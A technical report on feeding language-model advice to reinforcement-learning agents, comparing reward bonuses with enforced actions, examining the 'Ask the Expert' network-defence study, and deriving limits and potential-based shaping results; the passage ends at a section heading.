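# Language-model advice in reinforcement learning: rewarding it or enforcing it

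## Reinforcement learning and the places where advice can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards from its surroundings, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Researchers use the method for tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as steering robots, playing games or defending computer networks. Learning is often slow, and an agent may need a very large number of attempts to discover that a locked door needs a key. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more) can supply that fact at once.

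Researchers have therefore begun to let language models advise such agents. In this report, the agent in training is the *learner*, the language model is the *adviser*, and the action, subgoal or plan it proposes is a *recommendation*. Software can execute the recommendation in place of the learner's own choice, or it can give the learner a small extra reward for choosing the same action, which leaves every choice with the learner. Both methods are older than language models. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020), a review of agents that learn with outside help, describes human advisers whose input either alters the reward or overrides the agent's usual way of selecting actions.

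### Observation, action and reward

At each time step, the learner receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of network alerts, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the learner, changes in response and returns a reward and a new observation. In *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024) write one turn of this loop as (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The state is the full situation, and the observation may reveal only part of it. For example, a network defender receives alerts about an intruder's effects and has to guess where the intruder is. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

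The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + gamma × r₂ + gamma² × r₃ + …

Suppose that gamma is 0.9 and the learner is at a fork. A safe path yields a reward of 10 on the fifth step. A bridge yields a reward of 10 on the second step with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 it collapses and the reward on that step is −10. All other rewards are zero. The path is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, and the bridge is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 3.6.

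These two numbers are *action values*. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the learner picks the path and the bridge equally often, the fork has a state value of 5.0805, so the path has an advantage of +1.4805 and the bridge has an advantage of −1.4805. Many training methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

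An adviser that always recommends the bridge is giving plausible advice, since the bridge is short and usually holds. The advice would be correct if the bridge held more than about 86% of the time. At 70%, following it lowers the learner's expected return by 6.561 − 3.6 = 2.961 on every visit. The difference in expected return between the best action and another action is called the *action gap*.

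The learner has to estimate these values from experience, which requires sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. This is called exploration. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability epsilon. A single try of each action is rarely enough. A learner that crosses the bridge once has a 70% chance of getting a return of 9, which is more than the path ever gives, so its first estimates would probably match the advice.

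### Why rare rewards make learning slow

The fork gives some reward within five steps, but many tasks give a reward only at the end, and only on success. If a task has four possible actions per step and a single sequence of ten actions reaches the goal, random choice finds that sequence about once in a million attempts, and every attempt before that gets zero reward.

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes two further difficulties. First, rewards arrive many steps after the actions that earned them, so the learner has little evidence about which actions deserve credit. Second, early in training the learner has seen too little reward to tell actions apart, so its value estimates are nearly the same for all of them. The advantages it computes are then close to zero or mostly noise, and an update multiplied by a near-zero advantage hardly changes the policy.

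In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) trained baseline learners without advice in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions in simple English. On the easiest task, walking up to an object in a room, the learner passed 50% success after 1.08 million steps and finished at 100%. On the hardest, picking up an object that the instruction identifies by its location, it never reached 25% and finished at 17.2%. On a task this hard, a decent hint about the next action could save much blind search, which is the main reason to use an adviser.

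### On-policy and off-policy learning

Learning algorithms differ in whose actions they can learn from, and this decides how easily an adviser can take over a choice. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and corrects it after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey of the older work with human teachers, give the rule as

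Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + alpha × [r + gamma × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where alpha is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The formula uses the best-looking next action, whether or not the learner goes on to take it. It makes no difference to the update who chose a, either. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*: it can learn about the best policy from actions that some other policy selected, including an adviser's. (SARSA, a near twin that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, labels on-policy, puts the value of the next action the learner really takes where Q-learning has the maximum.)

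PPO (proximal policy optimization) is *on-policy*. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action in the batch, adjusts the policy, and then collects a new batch. For each action it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping this ratio removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2 either way, raising an action's probability from 0.50 to beyond 0.60 brings no further gain in that round. All of this assumes that the learner's own policy produced the batch. If software swaps in the adviser's action, the old probability in the ratio is no longer the probability with which the action was chosen, and the update can go wrong unless the designer corrects for it. Q-learning doesn't need this correction. PPO doesn't need it either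 when the advice enters as a reward bonus, because the learner still picks the actions.

### From text to a legal action

A language model's text has to be converted into an action from the learner's fixed list. In Jain and Grossmann's system, the language model receives the task, the learner's latest actions and the room as a grid of letters. It replies with some reasoning, an action number and a subgoal. For a task about a purple key, one reply gave action 2 ("move forward") and the subgoal of going next to the key. Software extracts the number, which refers to the same action in the learner's list. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 such recommendations by hand and found that 73% matched the best action.

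A recommendation can also be less specific. Najar and Chetouani distinguish low-level instructions, which name the next action, from high-level instructions, which name a goal without specifying the steps to reach it.

Free-form replies need more processing. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) trained a defender for a simulated network of 13 machines and asked a language model to name an action and a machine. Their software searches the reply for the first valid action and the first valid machine. If either is missing, it scores every legal option by how similar its meaning is to the reply and takes the closest. This always yields a legal action, even when the reply makes no sense. The similarity score is also not very reliable. In an earlier test of candidate models, where the right answer was to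 restore a compromised operational server, the reply "Allow Enterprise1 80" scored 0.87 and an acceptable alternative scored only 0.76.

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the model to a short vocabulary and discards replies that the software cannot parse. This seems safer than guessing a recommendation, since a wrong guess can mislead the learner and a discarded reply only leaves it without one hint.

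The wording and order of a prompt can also affect a model's choices, so a legal action may still be poorly reasoned. Tholl and colleagues found that their model favoured machines with "enterprise" in the name, against explicit instructions. After they replaced the names with neutral labels, it favoured machines that came early in the prompt, so they listed the machines in order of importance.

### Six entry points in one time step

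Return to the fork, with the learner about to choose and the adviser recommending the bridge. The recommendation can enter at six places.

Advice can enter the *observation*. Jain and Grossmann add the recommended action to what the learner observes, along with a flag that is 1 when a recommendation is present and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training then determines how much the learner's policy relies on the recommendation.

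Advice can enter the *action probabilities*, after the policy has computed them and before it draws an action. An action mask lowers the probability of every action the adviser did not recommend, or sets it to zero. *SoftPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system that picks steps for cleaning and preparing data, uses a gentler method. It adds the logarithm of the language model's probability for each option to the learner's own value estimate and a score from a third model, then turns the totals into probabilities.

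It can replace the *executed action*. The learner draws the path, and an override sends the bridge to the environment.

It can enter the *reward*, once the environment has responded. A match bonus adds a small amount b if the learner's action agrees with the recommendation:

r′ = r + b if a is the recommended action, and r′ = r otherwise.

Advice can also enter the *training loss*, the quantity that an update is meant to reduce. Tholl and colleagues add the term −log π(a*|s), where π(a*|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recommended action a*. This term is about 0.69 when the probability is one half, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. Reducing it directly makes the policy more likely to choose the bridge, whichever way the learner went.

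Last, advice can enter the *value estimate*. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a learner that keeps a second set of values built from the advice alone. These values influence the learner's choices with a weight that falls to zero, and the task's reward does not change. Nourzad and Joe-Wong similarly add to the advantage a term that is derived partly from the adviser and fades during training.

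Other authors classify these places differently. Najar and Chetouani list four stages: reward function, value function, policy and decision. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which concerns teams of learners in factories, lists the policy, the reward, the observation or communication channel, and a layer above the learners that turns broad goals into subgoals or constraints. That layer still has to influence each learner through one of the six places, for instance by adding a subgoal to its observation or limiting its actions.

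### Soft guidance and enforcement

Many papers call their own method "soft" and its rivals "hard", but they use these terms differently. Chang and colleagues use "hard constraint" to mean a rule that removes options from the search. Jain and Grossmann use the term more broadly, to include any design in which the language model's output directly modifies the reward. By their usage, a match bonus is a hard constraint, even though the learner can ignore it at every step.

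Three questions describe a method better than its label does: who chooses the executed action, how far one piece of advice can influence the learner, and whether the trained learner still needs the adviser. The first question determines how a method is classified. A method is *soft guidance* if the learner's own policy chooses the executed action from all the legal ones, and the advice changes only what the learner observes, what rewards it receives or how it updates. It is *enforcement* if the advice determines or restricts the executed action.

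| Where the advice enters | Who chooses the executed action | How far one recommendation can move the learner | Need for the adviser after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Learner | No fixed limit; training sets the weight of the hint | Usually yes, since the policy takes the hint as an input |
| Action probabilities | Learner, within what the adviser leaves open | From a slight tilt to a complete ban | Only if the change stays in place |
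| Executed action | Adviser | The whole action | Only if the overrides continue |
| Reward | Learner | At most the bonus, on that step's reward | No |
| Training loss | Learner | Depends on the weight of the extra term | No |
| Value estimate | Learner | Depends on a weight that usually fades | No |

Advice that changes the action probabilities can either guide the learner or override it. A slight change leaves the learner in charge in practice, while a mask that sets the probability of every action but the advised one to zero removes the learner's choice. The difference between guiding and overriding can be small. In SoftPipe, the convergence proof by Chang and colleagues assumes that the language model gives every option a probability above zero. If an option's probability is exactly zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, which no finite value estimate can outweigh, so the guidance bans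 the option.

At the fork, a permanent override sends the learner over the bridge on every visit, at an average cost of 2.961, regardless of what it has learned. Removing the override after training does not fix this immediately, because even a Q-learner, which can learn from the adviser's actions, has never taken the path and has no experience from which to estimate its value. Under soft guidance, the learner can try the path from the first episode, although it may do so very rarely if the guidance favours the bridge strongly enough.

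## How a recommendation becomes a reward bonus

A match bonus gives the learner a little extra reward when its action agrees with the recommendation. A working system also needs rules for which situations to ask about, how much to reward second-best actions, and how long each recommendation applies. Martinez and colleagues combine such rules in *Ask the Expert* (October 2026). Their system trains a defender for a simulated computer network, consults a language model occasionally during training, and stops using it afterwards.

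### The network defence task

Martinez and colleagues train their defenders on the first two CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, CC1 and CC2, which began as public competitions. Both simulate a factory network of 13 machines. Tholl and colleagues also tested language-model advice in CC2, but they applied it through an action mask and an extra loss term.

An intruder starts with full control of one user's computer and tries to reach the operational server, which keeps the factory running. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes two scripted attackers. B-line starts with the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

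The defender has 145 actions in CC2. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. The other eleven (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy) each apply to one of the 13 machines. Remove expels the intruder only if it does not yet have full control of the machine. Restore works even then, because it resets the machine to its original configuration, but it also interrupts the people who use the machine. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

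reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I

Here H and S are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers that the intruder fully controls. R is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the intruder disrupted the operational server; each is 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts 1 from H because the defender can never clean the intruder's first machine.

A perfect score is therefore 0. Over 100 steps, the winning CC2 entry lost about 13.8 points against B-line and 16.6 against Meander. CC1 has the same penalties but fewer actions. Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2024) report in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* that their winning CC1 entry lost 8.09 points against B-line and 4.58 against Meander.

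### From alerts to a question

The defender observes four bits per machine, which record whether the intruder has scanned or attacked the machine and how much access the intruder seems to have. Ask the Expert selects situations that are hard for the defender and describes these signs of compromise in a short text. The text contains only what the defender can see, so the adviser knows no more than the defender about where the intruder is.

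The software then chooses which descriptions go into the prompt. Martinez and colleagues favour situations on the *frontier*, the part of the network where the intrusion is advancing. A random sample would mostly describe the machines that turn up far more often than others in the learner's experience. The emphasis shifts to other machines as the intruder moves.

To check this sampler, they measured how evenly the machines appear in the learner's experience and in the prompts. Their measure is normalised entropy:

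evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

where pᵢ is the share of machine i among n machines. The result is 1 if all machines appear equally often and 0 if only one appears. If one of 13 machines had a share of 88% and the other twelve had 1% each, the evenness would be about 0.26. In a representative run against B-line, the prompts kept covering a range of frontier machines and did not collapse onto the most common one. Martinez and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how the sampler works, and not as evidence that it improves the defence.

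The software calls the adviser only 13 times in a training run of 300,000 steps. PPO collects experience in batches called rollouts, here of 2,048 steps each, so the run contains 146 complete rollouts. The first call comes after rollout 20, at step 40,960, and the rest follow every 10 rollouts until rollout 140.

This count assumes that the learner practises in a single copy of the simulated network. Martinez and colleagues cite Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which applies the rollout length to each copy separately (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). With four copies, a rollout would hold 8,192 steps, so the whole run would include only two calls, the first at step 163,840.

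A small number of calls can still be useful. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller that estimates before each step whether a call is worthwhile. On BabyAI's task of walking up to an object, the controller made about 75 calls over 60 episodes and raised the average return by 0.029 compared with a learner that never asked. Asking at every opportunity took about 3,400 calls and lowered the return. But a simple schedule that made the same number of calls as the controller, all early, did about as well. The learner executes the advice it accepts, so the result applies only loosely to reward bonuses. Still, it gives little reason to think that Ask the Expert would gain much from timing its calls more cleverly.

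### From an answer to a bonus

The software discards replies that it cannot parse and stores the rest in a table, which sorts the actions for each machine into tiers with weights of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Martinez and colleagues also wrote a default into the table by hand, which gives Restore the full weight on any machine that the adviser has not mentioned.

The learner meanwhile acts on its own policy. After it has collected a rollout, the software compares the logged actions with the table and changes the rewards:

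r′ = r + beta × w

Here r is the task's own reward, w is the tier weight of the chosen action on the chosen machine, and beta is 0.01. An action in no tier has a weight of zero.

Suppose the intruder has just gained full control of an enterprise server and otherwise controls only its first machine. Suppose also that the table ranks the actions for this server, from first to last, as Restore, Remove, Analyse and a decoy. If Restore succeeds and the intruder makes no further progress, the rewards are as follows.

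| Learner's action on the server | Tier weight | Task reward | Bonus | Reward used in training | Task reward on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 1.0 | −1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Remove | 0.5 | −1 | 0.005 | −0.995 | −1 |
| Analyse | 0.3 | −1 | 0.003 | −0.997 | −1 |
| Decoy | 0.15 | −1 | 0.0015 | −0.9985 | −1 |

On the first step, the task's own reward is the same for all four of these actions. Restore itself carries a 1-point penalty, and the other three incur the same penalty because they leave the server under the intruder's control, so only the bonus gives Restore an immediate advantage.

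One step later, the consequences outweigh the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no bonus on the second step, the two-step return is −0.99 for Restore and −1.985 for Remove, a difference of 0.995. If the table had wrongly ranked Remove first and Restore second, Restore would still have had the higher return, by 0.985. So in this case, bad advice would hardly matter to a learner that had already seen what happens next, though it would matter more to one that had not.

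The total bonus over an episode is also small. A learner that earned the full weight on all 100 steps would collect 100 × 0.01 × 1.0 = 1.0, which equals the penalty for a single Restore. This cap also limits the harm wrong advice can do, as shown in the next section.

The software has to add the bonuses before PPO computes the advantages, because the policy update uses the advantages and not the rewards directly. The order is easy to get wrong. Stable-Baselines3, for example, computes the advantages before it calls the user's end-of-rollout code. Bonuses added at that point change the log but don't affect learning unless the designer recomputes the advantages.

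What the bonus depends on may matter more than its size. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) tested much larger bonuses in CC2, giving the defender 0.1 or 1.0 on every step that would normally have earned a reward of 0. Against B-line, the final 100-step scores were −15.457 with the small bonus, −15.849 with the large one and −15.993 without any. Neither improvement was statistically significant, and the defenders learned at about the same speed as without a bonus. They received these bonuses whenever the network was quiet, whatever they had done to keep it that way. A match bonus depends directly on the action, so it gives the learner information that the task's own reward may provide only much later.

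### Expiry of stored advice

A recommendation can go out of date. Restoring a server makes sense while the intruder controls it, but wastes a point once the server is clean. Martinez and colleagues therefore give stored advice a time-to-live, after which following it no longer earns a bonus.

The paper does not state how long advice lasts, and this could matter a great deal. Consecutive calls to the adviser are 20,480 steps apart, or about 205 episodes of 100 steps. Advice that lasts until the next call would influence hundreds of new intrusions, most of which the adviser never saw. If advice expires much sooner, the hand-written default would presumably apply for most of training.

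The idea of retaining advice is older than language-model advisers. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learners that retain a human user's advice, whereas earlier methods used each piece once and discarded it. Retaining advice sped up learning, as long as the user was accurate enough.

Advice can also fade gradually. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) reuse stored advice with a probability that starts at 80% and falls over time. Their learner executes the stored action, so it chooses more of its own actions as the advice fades. A reward bonus could fade similarly if its weight shrank with age. That would avoid the sudden change in reward when a fixed time-to-live runs out, though PPO would still be learning from a reward that changes during training.

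Any system that stores advice must also recognise when the advice applies. Ask the Expert stores its advice separately for each machine, which is simple, but the right action on one machine can depend on what is happening elsewhere in the network. Liang and Cruz found a similar problem with an earlier method that sorts situations into clusters and stores one piece of advice per cluster. For a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, the usual procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave only two. Very different situations can then fall into the same cluster, and advice for one may be wrong for another.

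Their alternative uses a neural network to compress the last 16 states into a short code. The learner finds the stored codes most similar to the current one and reuses their advice only if they largely agree on the action. This improved learning early in training, especially in complex tasks where the learner could observe only part of the state. Network defence is a task of that kind, so a similar check might help there.

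It is less clear that elaborate expiry rules are worth the trouble. Shihab and colleagues block the reuse of stored advice if the action fails a safety check, if the situation is too unlike those used to calibrate the system, or if a detector finds that conditions have changed. They count this rule as a contribution only if it beats both a simple time-to-live baseline and a system that stores nothing.

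### Why the learner keeps control

Martinez and colleagues had practical reasons for not letting the language model act. A language model is slow to answer, and a network defender has to respond quickly. Operators would also have to trust the model's choices on a live network, and the defender would depend on the model for as long as the defender was in service.

A reward bonus avoids these problems after training because the software discards the adviser and keeps only an ordinary PPO policy, which maps observations to actions. The delay is also tolerable during training, since the software calls the adviser 13 times over 300,000 steps instead of at every step, as it would if the adviser chose every action.

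The problem of trust partly remains, because the adviser has influenced what the policy learned. Martinez and colleagues do not claim *policy invariance*, meaning that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, so a defender that is optimal under the altered reward could in principle be slightly worse at the original task.

### Results in the four settings

Martinez and colleagues compared their system with plain PPO and with several versions of *potential-based shaping*. This older technique gives every state a score, then adds to the reward gamma times the next state's score minus the current state's score. Their versions calculate the scores from the defender's observations, so the learner earns extra reward for reaching a higher-scoring state, whichever action led there.

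The experiments tested each method against both attackers in CC1 and CC2, giving four settings. Early and midway through training, Ask the Expert scored substantially higher than plain PPO. It also had a higher average score than every potential-based version at every reported checkpoint in all four settings. Its lead over them was especially large in CC1 and against Meander. In CC2, the potential-based versions caught up somewhat as training went on, but Ask the Expert had the highest final average in all four settings.

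The result is consistent, but its precision is hard to judge. The published CC2 curves show the average over independently trained learners, with a band of one standard error on either side. Martinez and colleagues do not state how many learners they trained. The standard deviation between learners is twice the standard error for four learners and five times for 25, so a narrow band could correspond to quite different amounts of variation.

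The training runs were also short. A run of 300,000 steps is 3,000 episodes of 100 steps, whereas Bates and colleagues trained each of their 2023 defenders for 75,000 episodes. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), the CC2 defenders trained for 2.5 million steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence of faster learning but weaker evidence of a better final defender. The lead over potential-based shaping was already shrinking in CC2 and might have vanished with more training.

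Bates and colleagues also point out in the 2026 paper that the benchmark's own score can miss an intrusion, because an intruder can take over a machine and lose it again before the reward is calculated at the end of the step. They instead count the largest number of machines compromised at any moment in the step. This could matter for Ask the Expert, because a bonus for Restore may encourage defenders to clean up after intrusions, and the usual score can miss those cleaned up within the same step.

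### How much of the gain comes from the adviser

The comparison with plain PPO tests the whole system, including the hand-written default, which is useful advice by itself. Restore is the only action that removes an intruder who has full control of a machine. An untrained learner that picks among the 145 actions at random will choose some form of Restore only about 9% of the time, and will restore a particular machine less than 1% of the time. A reward bonus for Restore could therefore speed up learning without any language model.

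The timing of the gains makes this a serious possibility. Martinez and colleagues report an improvement by 50,000 steps. If they used one copy of the network, the adviser had answered only one prompt by then, at step 40,960, and the learner had completed only four more rollouts. With two or more copies, the first call would have come after step 50,000, so the adviser could not have contributed to the early gain. The hand-written default may have had much longer to affect learning, if it was active during the first 20 rollouts.

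A run with the hand-written tiers alone would help to show whether the adviser's recommendations cause Ask the Expert's higher scores, but Martinez and colleagues report none. The potential-based baselines cannot replace that run because they lack both the recommendations and any bonus for particular actions. Their lower scores suggest that rewarding particular actions works better here than rewarding better-looking states, but they do not show that a language model has to choose those actions. Another useful control would be to shuffle the adviser's recommendations among the machines. If the shuffled advice worked equally well, its content could hardly be the cause of the higher scores.

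Part of the gain might also come from correcting the benchmark's reward. Bates and colleagues argue that detailed rewards such as the one in CC2 weigh actions against damage arbitrarily, and that this can lead a defender to worse strategies. They tested simpler rewards in another simulator, Yawning Titan. The best one gave +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were. Defenders trained with it lost fewer machines to the intruder, on average, than those trained with a detailed reward that also penalized actions. Even without those penalties, defenders trained with simple rewards could learn to use the penalized actions sparingly. A learner in CC2 may likewise avoid Restore too much at first because it loses a full point for each use, in which case any bonus for Restore would help. But a bonus of 0.01 offsets only 1% of that penalty, which seems too little to make a large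 difference so early.

### The effect of reward normalisation

The bonus may be larger in practice than 0.01 suggests. Training programs often rescale rewards to keep them in a convenient range, and the effect of the bonus depends on whether the software adds it before or after rescaling. Martinez and colleagues do not make the order clear.

Stable-Baselines3, the library they cite, does this with an optional environment wrapper (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*). The wrapper tracks the discounted sum of past rewards and estimates its standard deviation. It then divides each reward by that estimate and clips the result to between −10 and 10.

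Suppose the standard deviation is 20. Dividing by it shrinks the penalty for Restore from 1 to 0.05 and the penalty for a disrupted operational server from 10 to 0.5. If the software adds the bonus before dividing, the bonus shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0005 and still offsets 1% of the Restore penalty. If the software adds the bonus afterwards, it stays at 0.01 and offsets 20% of the penalty. Over 100 steps, the bonuses could then total up to 20 points on the task's original scale, which is more than the winning CC2 entry loses in a whole episode against either attacker.

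Martinez and colleagues describe adding the bonus to logged rewards, and the training loop in Stable-Baselines3 logs rewards after they leave the wrapper. If they used the wrapper and changed the log directly, they added the bonus after normalisation. That would make a large early effect easier to explain. It would also mean that the real size of the bonus changed during training, because the standard deviation changes as the defender improves.

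PPO can be sensitive to such differences in scale. When Bates and colleagues divided all CC2 rewards by 10 in their 2023 experiments, the final score against Meander fell from −16.996 to −43.695, although the score against B-line barely changed. Anyone reproducing Ask the Expert would therefore need to know the order of the two steps as well as the value of beta.

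## When a bonus changes which behaviour is best

Designers add a match bonus so that the learner finds good behaviour sooner. But the learner is trained to maximise its total reward, which includes the bonus. If the bonus is too large, or the learner can collect it too often, a worse behaviour earns the most training reward, and more training reinforces that behaviour.

### The action gap as a threshold

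At the fork, the safe path is worth 6.561 and the bridge is worth 3.6. If the learner gets a one-off bonus b for following the adviser onto the bridge, the bridge is worth 3.6 + b in training. The path remains best until b exceeds the action gap of 2.961.

With a bonus of 1, the path is worth 6.561 and the bridge 4.6, so a learner that estimates both values correctly still takes the path. With a bonus of 3, the bridge is worth 6.6, and the learner settles on it instead. The final policy loses nothing until the bonus exceeds the gap between the two values without the bonus, and then it loses that whole gap on every visit.

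Designers rarely know the gap, because it is a difference between values that the learner has yet to learn. Gaps also vary a lot within one task, and they tend to be small for actions that only waste time. Suppose the learner can also wait at the fork for a step. Waiting once and then taking the path is worth 0.9 × 6.561 = 5.905, only 0.656 less than taking the path at once. If the adviser recommended waiting, a bonus of 0.7 would make the learner wait, although it is far too small to send the learner over the bridge.

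### Bonuses that the learner can collect again and again

If it pays to wait once, it pays to wait again. A bonus of 1 on every step of an endless wait is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

This is more than the path's expected return of 6.561, so the learner never leaves the fork. The same sum applies to any loop in which every step earns the bonus.

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalize riding away from it. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected a reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

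Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth enough times collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward.

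The failure also occurs with PPO. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained learners to cross small grid worlds, with a bonus whenever the straight-line distance to the goal shrank and no penalty when it grew. A learner can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions. Repeating this loop forever is worth about 2.0, whereas reaching the goal is worth less than 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. The bonus rewarded progress rather than following advice, but a bonus for following an adviser that always recommended moving closer to the goal would create a similar loop.

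Giving each bonus only once prevents this accumulation, but the first problem remains because a one-off bonus can still exceed an action gap. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes both points about rewards written by language models, and adds that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes when the learner can delay the end.

In the network defence task of *Ask the Expert*, the defender cannot extend an episode beyond 100 steps, but it can repeat a recommended action to collect the bonus again. The penalty for repeatedly restoring a clean server would far exceed the bonus, but analysing a machine has no penalty of its own. A defender with nothing useful to do could therefore gain a little by analysing whichever machine is favoured in the table.

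### A limit on the loss

If a bonus always lies between 0 and beta, there is a simple limit on how much it can reduce the agent's return on the original task, even with the worst possible adviser.

Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of its bonuses. B(π) is at least 0. It is at most beta + gamma × beta + gamma² × beta + …, which equals beta / (1 − gamma). Now let π* be the best policy under the task's own reward and π′ the best policy under the reward with bonuses. Since π′ is best under the second reward,

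J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*) ≤ beta / (1 − gamma)

The left-hand side is the true value lost. The limit doesn't depend on how the adviser's recommendations are chosen, so it holds even if they are chosen to do harm. No general proof can give a smaller limit, because the loss at the fork almost reaches this one. A bonus just above 0.6561 per step makes endless waiting best there, and the learner gives up the whole 6.561. The limit for that bonus is just above 0.6561 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.561.

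*Ask the Expert* sets beta to 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on lost reward is 1 point, or about 0.63 counting only the 100 steps of an episode. So although Martinez and colleagues do not claim policy invariance, any change in the best policy could reduce reward only slightly, provided the software adds the bonus before it rescales rewards. If it adds the bonus after dividing rewards by 20, as in the earlier example, the limit would be about 12.7 points, and the loss could be substantial.

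The limit also implies that no worse action can become best if beta / (1 − gamma) is smaller than every gap between a best action and a worse one. At the fork with the option to wait, the smallest gap is 0.656, so a bonus below 0.0656 per step cannot change the best behaviour, whatever the adviser recommends. Waiting becomes best only at ten times that size, so a test based on this condition can reject many harmless bonuses. The test also requires knowing the gaps.

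### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, which Martinez and colleagues used as a baseline, needs no such knowledge. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of a state s, a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back down loses about as much. In Klassen's row of positions, the designer can set the potentials to 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping.

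Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. If a task never ends, gamma is below 1 and the potentials stay within a fixed range, then a policy is best under the shaped reward exactly when it is best under the original one.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

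[gamma Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [gamma² Φ(s₂) − gamma Φ(s₁)] + [gamma³ Φ(s₃) − gamma² Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After T steps, all that remains is

gammaᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, gammaᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. The same argument, starting from a state s and an action a, gives

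Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value under the shaped reward. All actions in a state shift by the same amount, so every action gap stays exactly as it was. A match bonus, in contrast, changes the gaps directly.

In the fork example, suppose a designer shares the adviser's mistaken view and gives the bridge a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. Stepping onto the bridge adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Leaving it, whether by crossing or by falling, adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 one step later, which is worth −4.5 at the fork. The two cancel, so the bridge is still worth 3.6. A plain bonus of 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge would have made it the best choice.

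The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, there is some task in which no policy that is best under the shaped reward is best under the original one. Such a reward can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, a one-off bonus of 1 on the bridge isn't potential-based, but the path remains best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a *given* task. Potential-based shaping suits cases where the designer doesn't know the task well enough to tell which other bonuses are safe, as is usually the case with a language model's advice.

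### A language model's progress score as the potential

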